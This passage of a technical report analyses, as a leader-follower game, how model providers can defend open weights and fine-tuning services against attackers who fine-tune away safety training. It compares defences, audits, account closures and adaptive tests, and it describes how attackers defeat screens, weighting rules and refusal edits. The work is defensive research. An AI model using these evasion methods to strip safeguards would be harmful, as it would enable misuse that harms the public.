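The right-hand side is the most the provider can make the attacker pay for its model. Suppose a substitute in the earlier example costs $300 and is just as useful. The attacker switches once the defence lasts more than 400 steps, and making it last longer has no further effect. The earlier figure of 1,800 steps to deter the attacker altogether assumed there was no substitute. If the substitute is instead worth $200 less, the limit rises to $500, or 800 steps.

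*Token Buncher* (2025) gives the computing time for one possible substitute, which is turning an openly available pretrained model into one that follows instructions. This takes 500 to 2,560 hours on a single processor, about 270 to 1,400 times as long as the paper's harmful fine-tuning attacks, which therefore take a little under two hours. If undoing a defence made those attacks take ten times as long, they would still take less than 20 hours, far less than the substitute.

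Other substitutes may be much cheaper. An attacker could fine-tune a comparable safety-trained model that lacks the defence, at the cost of an ordinary harmful fine-tuning run, or just download a copy that someone else has already attacked. *Gradient Immunity* acknowledges part of this, noting that protection matters less against an attacker with enough resources to train or repurpose another model.

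A provider can raise the attacker's costs the most when its model is well ahead of the alternatives, because V − V_S is then large. This gap shrinks as other developers release better models. If every developer of comparable models adopted a strong defence, S would rise for all of them, but a single developer without one would bring it back down.

Even a defence that only sends attackers elsewhere may be worthwhile for the provider, since it reduces misuse of the provider's own model and perhaps its legal liability. The public benefits less, because much of the harm may still occur with another model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a test in which developers fine-tune a model for misuse before release and compare it with existing open and closed models. Providers could use the same comparison to estimate how much harm a defence could prevent if attackers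 can switch models.

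## What can a fine-tuning service do that an open release cannot?

Unlike an open release, a fine-tuning service can respond to the attacker's data before, during and after training, and it can close the attacker's account.

### A rule instead of a set of weights

With an open release, the provider commits to the weights θ, and the attacker chooses the training algorithm. With a service, the training algorithm is part of the provider's strategy. The provider commits to a rule R that turns any uploaded dataset D into either a finished model, R(D), or a rejection, and the attacker then chooses D. The provider wants a rule that keeps H(R(D)) low for the worst D the attacker can produce, where H(R(D)) is the harmfulness of the finished model, and still gives honest customers the models they paid for.

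In the one-parameter model, an open release could survive 20 attack steps only by accepting a capability loss of 15.6. A service could survive them with no capability loss if it could recognize the harmful gradient and applied it at a tenth of its normal strength. The weight would then move a hundredth of the remaining distance to 1 at each step, instead of a tenth. Starting from 0, it would reach only 0.18 after 20 steps, short of the 0.2 at which the attack succeeds. An attacker with open weights would restore the full strength. The service gets this benefit only if it can tell which part of the data is harmful.

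A rule fixed in advance also gives the provider more options than deciding case by case. A provider that can say how it would treat each possible dataset can write those decisions into the rule, and it can also commit to responses that it would later be tempted to abandon. Suppose a service finds three harmful examples among 10,000. At that point, it may prefer to delete them and keep the fee rather than lose a customer. But if attackers expect deletion, they lose little when an attempt fails, while a known policy of closing the account makes every attempt risky. The policy is harsh on customers who included the examples by accident, so a provider might reserve it for repeated or severe cases.

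### Who leads when the attacker supplies the data

In research on data poisoning, the attacker is often the leader, as in the main experiments of *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. There, the attacker adds corrupted examples to a training set to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy, and the learner then trains on the whole set.

A fine-tuning service also receives the data before it trains, but it is still the leader if it fixed its training rule, with attackers in mind, before the data arrived. If its engineers instead decide how to handle each suspicious file as it arrives, the attacker is the leader.

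The poisoning paper notes that both orders can be realistic, depending on how aware the defender is of such attacks. It compares them on handwritten digit images, with corrupted examples equal to 3% of the training set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost.

| Classifier | Attacker leads | Defender leads |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Small neural network | 1.50 | 1.06 |
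| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 |

The attack did less damage in all three cases when the defender led. This only weakly supports having a fine-tuning service commit first, since the differences are well under one point and the attacker wanted to reduce accuracy, not remove refusals. The defender also had no special rule for suspicious data, because the experiment only swapped the two roles in the optimization.

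### Antibody: giving harmful examples less weight

*Antibody* reduces the influence of harmful examples while the customer's job runs. The provider prepares the model in the first two steps below and applies the last two to every job.

1. During safety training, the provider flattens the harmful loss around the current weights, much as Booster does, so that harmful examples produce small gradients when a job starts. Booster gives the flattening term a constant strength. Antibody recalculates the strength at each update and adds only as much as it needs to keep making the loss flatter.
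2. The provider simulates one harmful step and trains the model to refuse from the resulting weights. The weighting in the later steps relies on the model's tendency to refuse, so this tendency has to survive some exposure to harmful data.
3. During the customer's job, the training program compares the customer's answer y to each prompt x with a stock refusal y_r, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The score is r = log[π(y|x)/π(y_r|x)], where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer.
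4. The program turns the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1. Example i gets the weight exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r_j) over the batch, and the program multiplies the example's gradient by this weight.

Suppose a batch contains three harmless examples scored 2 and one harmful example scored −2. The harmful example gets a weight of 0.6% and the others get about 33% each. In ordinary training, each would count for 25%.

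The main tests used Llama 2 7B and training data that was 20% harmful. The table shows harmful scores as percentages. Lisa is an older defence that alternates between the customer's data and the provider's safety examples during training.

| Defence | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 |
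| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 |

Antibody almost eliminated harmful answers after training on the three narrow tasks, but after training on general instructions, its harmfulness score was twice Lisa's. For a service that lets customers train general assistants, this is the most worrying result in the table. The paper emphasizes the average over all four tasks, 7.0, which is the lowest of any method but hides this weakness. The general-instruction test was a single run with 100 passes through the data instead of 20, so the longer training may be partly responsible.

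The weighting accounts for part of the improvement. On school mathematics, flattening the loss lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0, adding the weights lowered it to 4.4, and adding the refusal training lowered it to 1.2. But a provider could get much of the same protection by combining two older methods. Across the three narrow tasks, Booster followed by Lisa averaged a harmful score of 1.8 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 1.3 for Antibody. On Gemma 2 9B, the combination did better than Antibody, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.7.

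Antibody also takes longer to run. Safety training took 5.8 hours instead of one, though the provider only does it once. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The paper describes the extra time per job as marginal in one place and as a particular concern in another. An increase of about three-quarters on every job would matter to a large service.

Harmfulness rose sharply when the learning rate reached ten times its default value. This would be a serious weakness in an open release because the attacker sets the rate. A service can forbid such high rates. If it lets customers multiply the default rate, it would need to cap the multiplier.

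### Inferring how safe each example is

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called the Bayesian Data Scheduler. The provider supplies a set of harmful questions with safe answers, and the method infers how safe each of the customer's examples is while training on both datasets. It needs no simulated attack and no harmful answers. "Adaptive" in the title refers to the defence, not the attacker, because the defence adjusts to each upload.

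Every customer example starts with the same weight. The training program then repeats these steps:

1. It updates the model on a batch of safety examples and a batch of the customer's examples, counting each customer example in proportion to its weight.
2. It compares the loss on each customer example with the weighted average loss over the customer's dataset. If the example's loss is below the average, its weight rises, and if it is above, its weight falls.
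3. It adds a little random noise to both updates. Because of the noise, the program samples from the plausible combinations of model and example weights instead of searching for a single best one.

Let s_i be the current share of example i, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let ℓ_i be its loss. Leaving out the noise, the program changes the number behind that share in proportion to

−s_i(ℓ_i − Σ s_kℓ_k).

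Suppose four examples have equal weights and losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The average loss is 1, so the first three gain weight, and the fourth loses weight three times as fast as each of the others gains it.

The method works if harmful examples have higher losses than harmless ones. Hu and colleagues expect this because the model is also being trained to refuse harmful requests, so it keeps assigning harmful answers a low probability. The method also needs to compare each example's loss with the average. In a version that reduced each weight according to the example's own loss alone, all the weights fell, and the model scored 0% on the customer's task.

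On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, the method's harmful score stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to 20%. Booster averaged 10.9 over the same range. When half the data was harmful, the method scored 1.2 and Booster scored 77.2. When all the data was harmful, the method scored 1.8, although Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safety examples in that test instead of the usual 1,000. The method added about 5% to the training time, so it needed much less extra computation per job than Antibody.

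Most of this protection seems to come from the safety examples. When 30% of the customer's data was harmful, training on both datasets without weighting gave a harmful score of 11.2, and the weighting lowered it to 1.2. Without the safety examples, the score was 78.1. The weighting also fails in that case, because the model isn't learning to refuse, so nothing in its training would make harmful answers unlikely.

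In the comparison with filtering, Hu and colleagues used a language model to identify harmful examples and removed them before training. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 35.2, and accuracy on film reviews was 90.0% instead of 93.7%. They attribute these results to the filter's hard decisions, which remove useful examples flagged by mistake and leave missed harmful ones with their full influence. That is plausible, but the safety examples may explain much of the difference in harmfulness.

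The burden on honest customers is less clear. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the defended model refused 21% outright and another 2% in part. Hu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the original model's limited understanding of language, but they don't report how often that model refused the same requests.

### Attackers who know the weighting rule

Neither method was tested against an attacker who designed data to defeat its weighting. The Antibody tests used harmful shares of up to 25%, various training lengths and learning rates, and one unfamiliar set of 100 harmful examples. These examples still scored lower than harmless ones, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how harmful the model became in this test.

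Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls what is in the data and how much of it is harmful, and who needs no knowledge of the model. They tested harmful data from two unfamiliar sources and an existing attack that changes how the examples are framed. The harmful score never rose above 1.9. These are useful tests of generalization, but the attackers were not trying to influence the losses that determine the weights.

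Antibody's weighting also cannot reduce the total influence of a batch in which every example is harmful, a case its tests did not cover. The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so lowering the weight of one harmful example raises the weight of others. The provider would need another check for uploads that are mostly harmful. The Bayesian Data Scheduler has the same limitation, but the safety examples still push the model towards refusing.

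In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) show that judging training examples or conversations one at a time is limited in principle, because an attack can consist entirely of items that are harmless on their own. The same limit probably applies to both weighting methods, because although they compare examples with one another, they still judge each one by the probability the model assigns to its answer.

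*Surgery* controls the training without judging the customer's examples, on the assumption that nobody can separate the harmful ones from the rest. At each update, the provider runs the model on the provider's own sets of harmful answers and refusals and examines its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. Heads often concentrate on a single position in the text, and the training penalizes any head whose concentration is stronger for harmful answers than for refusals. On average, the harmful score was 5 to 11 points lower than with six other defences that act during training. Here too, no attacker chose data with the penalty in mind.

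### Judging the dataset and the finished model

A service can look for patterns across an upload that no single example reveals. It might compare the upload with the customer's stated purpose, or check the answers for unusual regularities. Davies and colleagues warn that such patterns may be hard to find because training sets can be very large, and a customer's later use can include many unrelated, harmless conversations. A reviewer who doesn't know which examples belong together may have to consider a huge number of combinations.

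Testing the finished model avoids some of this difficulty, because a provider that can observe harm directly doesn't have to work out how the data might cause it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, by Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, introduces an auditing agent that examines the uploaded dataset and the model before and after training, so it can check a suspicion about the data against a change in behaviour. An outsider who tests only the tuned model cannot make that comparison.

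Tests of behaviour can still miss rare problems. Suppose a tuned model misbehaves on one in 1,000 of the prompts an auditor might try. An auditor who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the failure requires a trigger that only the attacker knows, random prompts are almost useless, and the auditor has to find clues in the data or inside the model.

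The provider can also repair a fine-tuned model before serving it. *Antibody* lists several methods, including one that removes weights associated with harmful behaviour and another that limits the weight changes to directions considered safe. These repairs depend less on the training settings than defences built into the original weights do. An attacker cannot undo the repair offline because the customer never receives the weights. If the service lets customers keep training a tuned model, however, a further job might weaken the repair.

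### Watching use and closing accounts

In a fine-tuning service, the game continues after a successful training attack because the attacker still has to send harmful requests to the provider's computers and receive the answers. The provider can filter those answers, and it can withdraw the model if it discovers the attack later.

Several checks are much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that the data screen, the model test and the monitoring of use each catch 60% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 6.4% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 40% get through. An attacker who knows about the checks will look for attacks that all three miss, so a provider should not multiply failure rates that it measured separately on ordinary attacks.

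Closing accounts makes repeated attempts harder. In another invented example, each job has a 20% chance of producing a harmful model unnoticed and a 30% chance of getting the account closed. In the remaining 50% of cases, the attacker can try again with the same account. Each account therefore has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, chance of success before the provider closes it. The attacker needs five jobs on average with or without closures, but closures raise the average number of accounts needed from one to 2.5.

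If a new account takes only an email address, closing accounts hardly hinders attackers. It hinders them much more if each account requires a verified identity, a separate payment method or a period of ordinary use. The provider also has to link accounts that belong to the same person, or the attacker can spread an attack across them and keep each one below the threshold for review.

### When most flagged jobs are honest

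Malicious jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate screen can flag mostly honest ones. In this hypothetical example, a service receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The screen wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999. The table compares a detection rate of 95%, which the provider might measure on known attacks, with a rate of 30% after attackers adapt.

| | 95% detection | 30% detection |
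|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs flagged | 95 | 30 |
| Honest jobs flagged | 999 | 999 |
| All flagged jobs | 1,094 | 1,029 |
| Malicious share of flagged jobs | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Malicious jobs missed | 5 | 70 |

Missed attacks rise fourteenfold, but total flags fall by only 6%, so a provider that tracked only the number of flags might not notice that its screen was failing. Reviewers would have to examine about 34 flagged jobs to find each malicious one, up from about 12.

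Rejecting every flagged job would turn away about ten honest customers for each attacker even before the attackers adapt, so the provider would do better to use the screen to choose jobs for a closer audit. Suppose the audit catches 90% of the malicious jobs it examines and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones. At the screen's original detection rate, the screen and audit together would stop about 86 malicious jobs and 10 honest ones. After the attackers adapt, the number of malicious jobs stopped would fall to 27, while the number of honest ones would stay at about 10.

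A better audit of the flagged jobs cannot find the 70 attacks the screen missed. If the provider also audited 1,000 unflagged jobs at random, the sample would include fewer than one of them on average. Random audits can reveal over time that the screen is failing, but they would stop few attacks at that rate. To catch most of the 70, the provider needs either a check that is practical to run on every finished model or a way to detect the attackers when they start asking for harmful answers.

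## Do real providers and attackers fit the model's assumptions?

A fine-tuning service that audits jobs and closes accounts fits the leader-follower model only if it follows its rules and attackers consider those rules. Open-weight releases fit better in this respect, because the provider cannot change the published weights and the attacker can inspect them. In both settings, it is less clear that attackers choose the best available attack, that the provider knows what kind of attacker it faces, or that one side's gain equals the other's loss.

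### Can a service keep its commitments?

A service can change its rules quickly and at any time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and, less than two months later, also excluded any that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI gives no safety reason, so the changes are not evidence that it was responding to an attack.

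If a provider changes its rules after each attack it discovers, the game becomes a repeated one. An attacker with a working method then has a reason to save it for something valuable, because the provider may block the method once it is used. Each time the provider reacts, it also reveals what it can detect. The provider can still be the leader in this game if it commits to a policy for changing its rules rather than to one fixed set of rules.

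Commitment can be valuable even when the attacker sees past inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a model where the attacker does see them and the inspector has to spread a few inspections over a longer period. In an invented example, a service has capacity for only one deep review in two months, and an attacker wants to attack once. A successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker and a failed one −1. The provider loses 1 from a successful attack and 0.5 from a failed one, which still takes up staff time.

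Let p be the probability that the provider uses its review in the first month. An attacker who strikes at once expects a payoff of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. An attacker who waits expects p, because the second month is safe for the attacker if the review has been used, and otherwise the attacker stays away. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/3. Without commitment, the provider reviews in the first month with probability 1/3, the attacker strikes at once with probability 2/3, and the provider's expected loss is 2/3. If the provider can commit to a probability slightly above 1/3, the attacker prefers to wait, and the expected loss falls to about 1/3.

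### Is a promise to audit credible?

The provider in that example had already paid for its review. A provider that has to pay extra for each audit is tempted to skip audits. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the simplest version of this problem. An inspector pays k to inspect and earns r for catching an offender. The offender gains g from the offence and pays a fine f if caught.

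Suppose an inspector gains r from catching an offender and each inspection costs k. If a share x of people offend, an inspection is worth xr − k, so inspecting is worthwhile only when x is above k/r. If everyone expected inspections, nobody would offend, and the inspector would then stop inspecting. In equilibrium, the offence rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g/f, where g is the gain from offending and f is the fine. A larger fine reduces inspections but not offences, because the offence rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. A provider that can commit avoids this problem because it can raise the penalty and keep the audit rate where it is.

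Suppose a deep audit costs $50. In the previous section's example of a service with 100,000 jobs, only 0.1% were malicious, so auditing a random job pays only if catching an attack is worth at least $50,000 to the provider. Of the jobs the screen flagged, 8.7% were malicious, so auditing one pays if a catch is worth at least about $575. A promise to audit flagged jobs is therefore much more credible than a promise to audit random ones, although the provider needs random audits to find out when the screen is failing.

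*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) finds that, in the contracts it studies, a principal who cannot commit to an audit policy has to accept some noncompliance and also audits more often than one who can.

If attackers doubt the provider's promise to audit, it has to audit more. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a committed and visible audit deters cheating when pΔ ≥ D, where p is the audit probability, Δ is the penalty and D is the cheater's gain. If people cannot observe the audits, their belief about p replaces p. With a penalty of $1,000 and a gain of $300, the provider has to audit 30% of jobs. If attackers believe it carries out only half the audits it promises, it has to audit 60%.

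Raising the penalty to $30,000 would reduce the required audit rate to 1%. The same analysis shows that a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations would run hardly any audits and impose enormous penalties. A service has less room to do this, because the heaviest penalty it can impose by itself is usually closing an account, and each wrongful closure loses it an honest customer.

Committing in advance also has a drawback, because it limits how a provider can use what it learns later. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares a verifier that commits in advance to a level of checking with one that decides later, using private information. At a fine-tuning service, for example, a reviewer might notice something odd that no rule anticipated. The provider could commit to a minimum number of random audits and leave its reviewers free to add more. An outside auditor who confirmed the number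 each quarter would make that promise easier to believe.

### What can the attacker observe?

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works but not the key, which is small and easy to replace after a leak. For a defended model, it helps to distinguish the method, its secret settings and the original weights.

Muhamed and colleagues apply the principle to DDO, the defence that adds decoy signals to mislead an attacker who tries to remove refusal. Their attacker knows that the provider used DDO but does not have the unedited model. Knowing the method helps the attacker, since removing 16 directions instead of one raised the ASR from 4% to 39% against the simplest version. Attempts to find and undo the edits recovered only part of the harmful behaviour. Giving the attacker more example prompts made little consistent difference, and the ASR stayed between 6% and 12%.

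The assumption that the attacker lacks the original weights holds only if the provider never released them. Llama 3 8B and the other models in these experiments were already public without the defence, so a real attacker could use those versions instead of the defended ones. DDO could protect a new model, but not one that people have already downloaded.

An open-weight release also has no key that the provider can replace. The file contains every setting the model needs to run, and the provider cannot change it after someone works out the defence. The defence stays secret only until one capable person publishes an analysis, and nobody seems to have measured how long that usually takes.

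A service's random draws and screening thresholds are something like a key. Attackers can learn a fixed threshold by seeing which jobs go through. If the threshold lies on a scale from 0 to 100 and each result halves the remaining range, seven jobs narrow it to less than one point. Around half might fail, so the attacker would lose three or four accounts if the provider closed one after each failure. The provider can also move the threshold, which makes the attacker start again.

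A provider might also mislead attackers about where it is weak. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models an attacker who searches many combinations of skills for the one the defender handles worst. If the defender can show false performance figures, the attacker picks a combination that isn't actually a weak point. The attacker then no longer benefits from having many options, and its gain falls to zero as the defender's capacity grows.

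This result depends on the attacker believing the figures. DDO relies on similar deception, and it became much less effective once the attacker made new estimates. Misleading people about an audit rate is no more promising, since *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* concludes that a leader can gain very little by misrepresenting its commitment.

### Do attackers choose the best attack?

Many attackers probably use whatever tool is available, without studying any defence. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found over 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behaviour on public sites, more than half packaged for consumer hardware. People had downloaded them tens of millions of times.

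An unsophisticated attacker can still be effective. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an automated tool that requires no expertise, counting its most successful result in 200 trials. It reached an ASR of 85.3% against ReFAT and 1.3% against RepBend. The researchers' own adaptive attack reached only 60% against ReFAT, although they judged the answers differently in that test.

The quantal response model describes attackers who usually, but not always, choose well. If option j is worth U_j to the attacker, the attacker chooses it with probability

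exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k),

where the sum covers all the options. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best response. Suppose two attacks are worth 0.2 and 0.4. At λ = 2, the attacker chooses the better one 60% of the time, and at λ = 50 almost always.

This changes the advice about ties. In the game with Up and Down, the leader gets almost 3.5 by playing Up with a probability p just below 1/2, because a perfect follower then plays Right. But at p = 0.49, Right is better for the follower by only 0.02. A follower who makes mistakes will hardly notice that difference, so the leader has to lower p to widen it.

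| Follower | Leader's payoff at p = 0.49 | Best p | Leader's payoff at best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 2.51 | 0.06 | 2.77 |
| λ = 10 | 2.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Perfect | 3.49 | Just below 0.5 | Almost 3.5 |

A leader loses less by wrongly expecting the follower to make mistakes than by wrongly expecting perfect play. A leader who plans for a follower with λ = 10 but meets a perfect one gets 3.32, a loss of less than 0.2. A leader who plans for a perfect follower but meets one with λ = 10 loses almost 0.7.

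Rahman, Sayed and colleagues found the same pattern in *Beyond Best Response* (2026), which simulates computer networks where a defender places decoys. In their main game, the standard plan would give the defender −76.92 if a perfect attacker broke ties in the defender's favor. But five targets were equally attractive, and an attacker who spread attacks among them left the defender with about −77.4. Plans that allowed for mistakes did better in all 36 combinations of assumed and actual λ, but only by 0.03 to 0.49 points.

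The benefit was much larger when the tied targets differed more in importance to the defender. With an older scoring system for the same network, the standard plan was expected to yield −63.1 but yielded about −80, while a plan for λ = 2 yielded −65.5 against an attacker of that type. The abstract's gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate set of games with rescaled payoffs, so they are of little use in judging either of these results.

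Rahman and colleagues also tried attackers who did not follow the quantal formula. One fixed plan did better than the standard plan against 12 of 18 attackers, and did worse by at most 0.24 points against those who concentrated on the single best target. All these games last one round, so the attacker never learns. But attackers of an open-weights model can keep trying on a private copy, so its provider should be cautious about relying on their mistakes.

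### Several kinds of attacker

A provider usually faces different types of people. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader does not know which type of follower it will meet but assigns a probability to each. It works out how each type would best respond to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best average result.

The report's first comparison of defences illustrates this. Under defence A, the ASR was 5% for a standard attack and 80% for an adaptive one, while under B it was 30% and 35%. If 10% of attackers adapt, the average is 12.5% for A and 30.5% for B, so A is better. B becomes better once more than about 36% adapt, or with only 10% if each success by an adaptive attacker does ten times as much harm. The choice can therefore depend on how many attackers adapt and how much harm they do, which a provider can only guess. Calculating the best commitment is also computationally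 hard with as few as two different followers, as *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes.

The most developed precedent is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the central server as the leader, which decides how to combine the devices' updates and clean up the finished model. An attacker controls some of the devices, and its type covers its aim, method and settings. Some types follow a fixed procedure, while others learn to exploit the server's defence.

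Li and colleagues object that an ordinary Bayesian strategy stays fixed throughout training, even though the server could learn about the attacker from each malicious update. Their server instead commits to a starting policy, θ, and a rule for adjusting it. Before the real training, it uses simulated attacks to choose a θ that will do well on average once adjusted, assuming that each type of attacker anticipates the adjustment. During the real training, it uses θ + ηg, where g is the direction of improvement it estimates from recent rounds and η is the size of the adjustment.

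In one test on an image classifier, some devices tried to ruin the model while others planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes a chosen mistake. A version of the method prepared against fixed attacks, including these, kept accuracy at 69% and let the backdoor work 21% of the time, compared with 60% and 84% for the best-tuned combination of two existing defences. In other tests, the full method adapted quickly to an attack not used in preparation. But when the backdoor's trigger was unknown, the backdoor still worked almost half the time at the end of training.

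The theory is similarly limited because it guarantees performance against an unfamiliar attack only to the extent that the attack resembles familiar ones, and it assumes that anything that helps the attacker hurts the defender. A fine-tuning service could adopt the general approach by adjusting its checks during a job or between jobs, but an open-weight provider could use only the preparation stage.

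### Honest customers respond too

Customers are also followers, and they can leave. Microsoft announced on its blog that it was extending GPT-4o training for existing customers while OpenAI was preparing to wind down its own fine-tuning service (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A provider whose checks are slow or often reject harmless data may lose customers to a competitor.

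Others will change what they upload. A hospital or security company whose files keep failing the screen might remove or reword the examples that cause the failures. Its data would then look more like that of an attacker trying to pass the same screen, and the provider's measured error rates would become outdated for both honest and malicious jobs.

Honest jobs also dominate any average over types. Suppose a check costs each of 99,900 honest customers the equivalent of $1 in delay and stops 60 of 100 attacks. The check is worthwhile if each of those 60 attacks would have done more than $1,665 of harm. A serious attack could easily exceed that, but the answer could change if the check drove many customers away.

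### When harm and gain differ

A zero-sum model is reasonable for an attacker whose only aim is to embarrass the provider, but less so for a criminal who wants money, since an attack can do enormous damage and earn the criminal only a small profit.

In this invented example, the provider can spread its effort over malware and spam (defence X) or concentrate on malware (defence Y). The attacker chooses one kind of misuse. Malware does 10 units of harm and spam does 3.

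| Defence | Attacker's gain from malware | Attacker's gain from spam | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 6 | 3 |

A provider that treats the attacker's gain as its own loss chooses X, because the attacker can gain at most 4 under X and 6 under Y. But the attacker then chooses malware, which does more than three times as much harm as the spam it would choose under Y.

The provider could instead assume that the attacker wants to cause as much harm as possible. It would then expect 10 units of harm under either defence and have no reason to prefer one. But 10 units would be an upper limit on the harm from one attack, whatever the attacker wants. The provider gets no such limit if it treats the attacker's gain as its own loss.

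Defence Y is the better choice only if the provider is right about what attackers want. If some attackers' payoff for malware is much higher than the one in the table, they will choose malware under Y too. A provider that is unsure can compare the defences under several plausible sets of attacker payoffs. If the ranking changes between sets, it can choose the defence with the lowest worst-case harm.

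## How should a defence be tested against an adaptive attacker?

Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker means searching many attacks, within a stated budget, for the attacker's best response. The result is still only a lower bound on the harm, but it is much more useful than the bound from a single fixed attack.

### The steps of a test

1. State what the attacker may change and spend. For open weights, the tester should allow any data, loss and training settings, as well as attacks that involve no training. For a fine-tuning service, the attacker usually controls the data and a few settings, and the budget should include jobs and accounts.
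2. Attack an undefended copy of the model in the same way, with its own search, because the best settings for one model may be poor for another.
3. Vary the random seeds and the settings. Qi and colleagues sometimes defeated RepNoise just by shuffling the attacker's data.
4. Extend the training, the data and the search until the harm levels off. If it is still rising when the money runs out, the report should say so.
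5. Measure harm and capability on the same checkpoint, and discard attacked models that fall below the attacker's capability floor.
6. Report the worst case, the average and every attack tried.

A tester who rebuilds a defence should also confirm that it works against the kind of attack its developers had in mind. Otherwise a failure may only show that the tester built it badly. Hossain and colleagues ran such checks for several defences in their benchmark, TamperBench. Their version of Booster cut Llama 2 7B's harmfulness after a fine-tuning attack from 0.18 to 0.03. Their version of RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did its developers' original code.

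A defence called CTRL left Llama 3 8B unable to answer general knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the cause was probably the data or the training settings rather than CTRL itself.

Keeping the highest score from a search slightly overstates the model's harmfulness. Suppose 40 attacked models all have a true harmfulness of 0.50, and each measurement is typically off by 0.03. The highest of the 40 measurements will then average about 0.56. The tester can correct this by measuring the highest-scoring model again on new prompts. Real differences between training runs need no correction, since an attacker can keep the most harmful run.

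### TamperBench

TamperBench follows most of these steps and uses a 10% limit on lost capability as the floor. For eight of its nine attacks, an optimization program chose the 40 combinations of settings for each model, using the results so far to pick each new one. The program could vary the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps, the prompt format and, where relevant, the size of the adapter.

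Hossain and colleagues did not search over settings for the ninth attack, which changes the model's internal representation of a prompt, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. The attack looked fairly mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but without that search, the result is a weaker bound than those for the other attacks.

For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case harmfulness was between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average over malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85. An attacker would therefore gain little by picking the best attack over a typical one.

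The gap was wider for some other models. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 after its developers' full training and the base version averaged 0.84, but their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. The extra training seems to help mainly against attackers who don't search. In the Llama 3 family, the fully trained versions were usually more harmful after an attack than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

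Very small models can look resistant for the same reason. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8B version. The two refused about equally often, but the small model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no safer. After a 30-trial search with one kind of attack, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

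TAR's advantage over the undefended model depends partly on the judge. Under a second automatic judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. CRL was close to the undefended model under both judges.

The search may have stopped before harm levelled off. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Adding two more optimizers to the search made no difference. The main tests used 1,350 examples, so an attacker with more data might do somewhat better.

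MMLU-Pro was a reasonable but incomplete measure of capability. When an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Changes in its score on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to changes in its MMLU-Pro score, so a provider worried about biological misuse has to test those skills separately.

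### The average and the worst case

In this invented example, a tester runs the same four attacks against two defences that preserve capability equally well. The figures are attack success rates (ASR).

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 26% | 90% |
| Defence B | 30% | 35% | 30% | 40% | 34% | 40% |

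Defence A has the better average and B has the better worst case. The average is the right figure if an attacker picks one of these four attacks at random and accepts the result. But an attacker with open weights can try all four in private and keep the most harmful model, so the worst case is the right figure for that attacker.

The ranking can change even if an attacker tries only two of the four attacks. An attacker who picks two at random and keeps the better result can expect an ASR of 47.5% against A and about 37% against B.

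The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the tester includes, as it did in the original TAR tests. Adding six more attacks that reach 5% against A would cut A's average to 13.5% but leave its worst case at 90%. For accidents, the provider should weight each kind of training data by how often customers use it, since an unweighted average of whatever the tester ran has no particular meaning.

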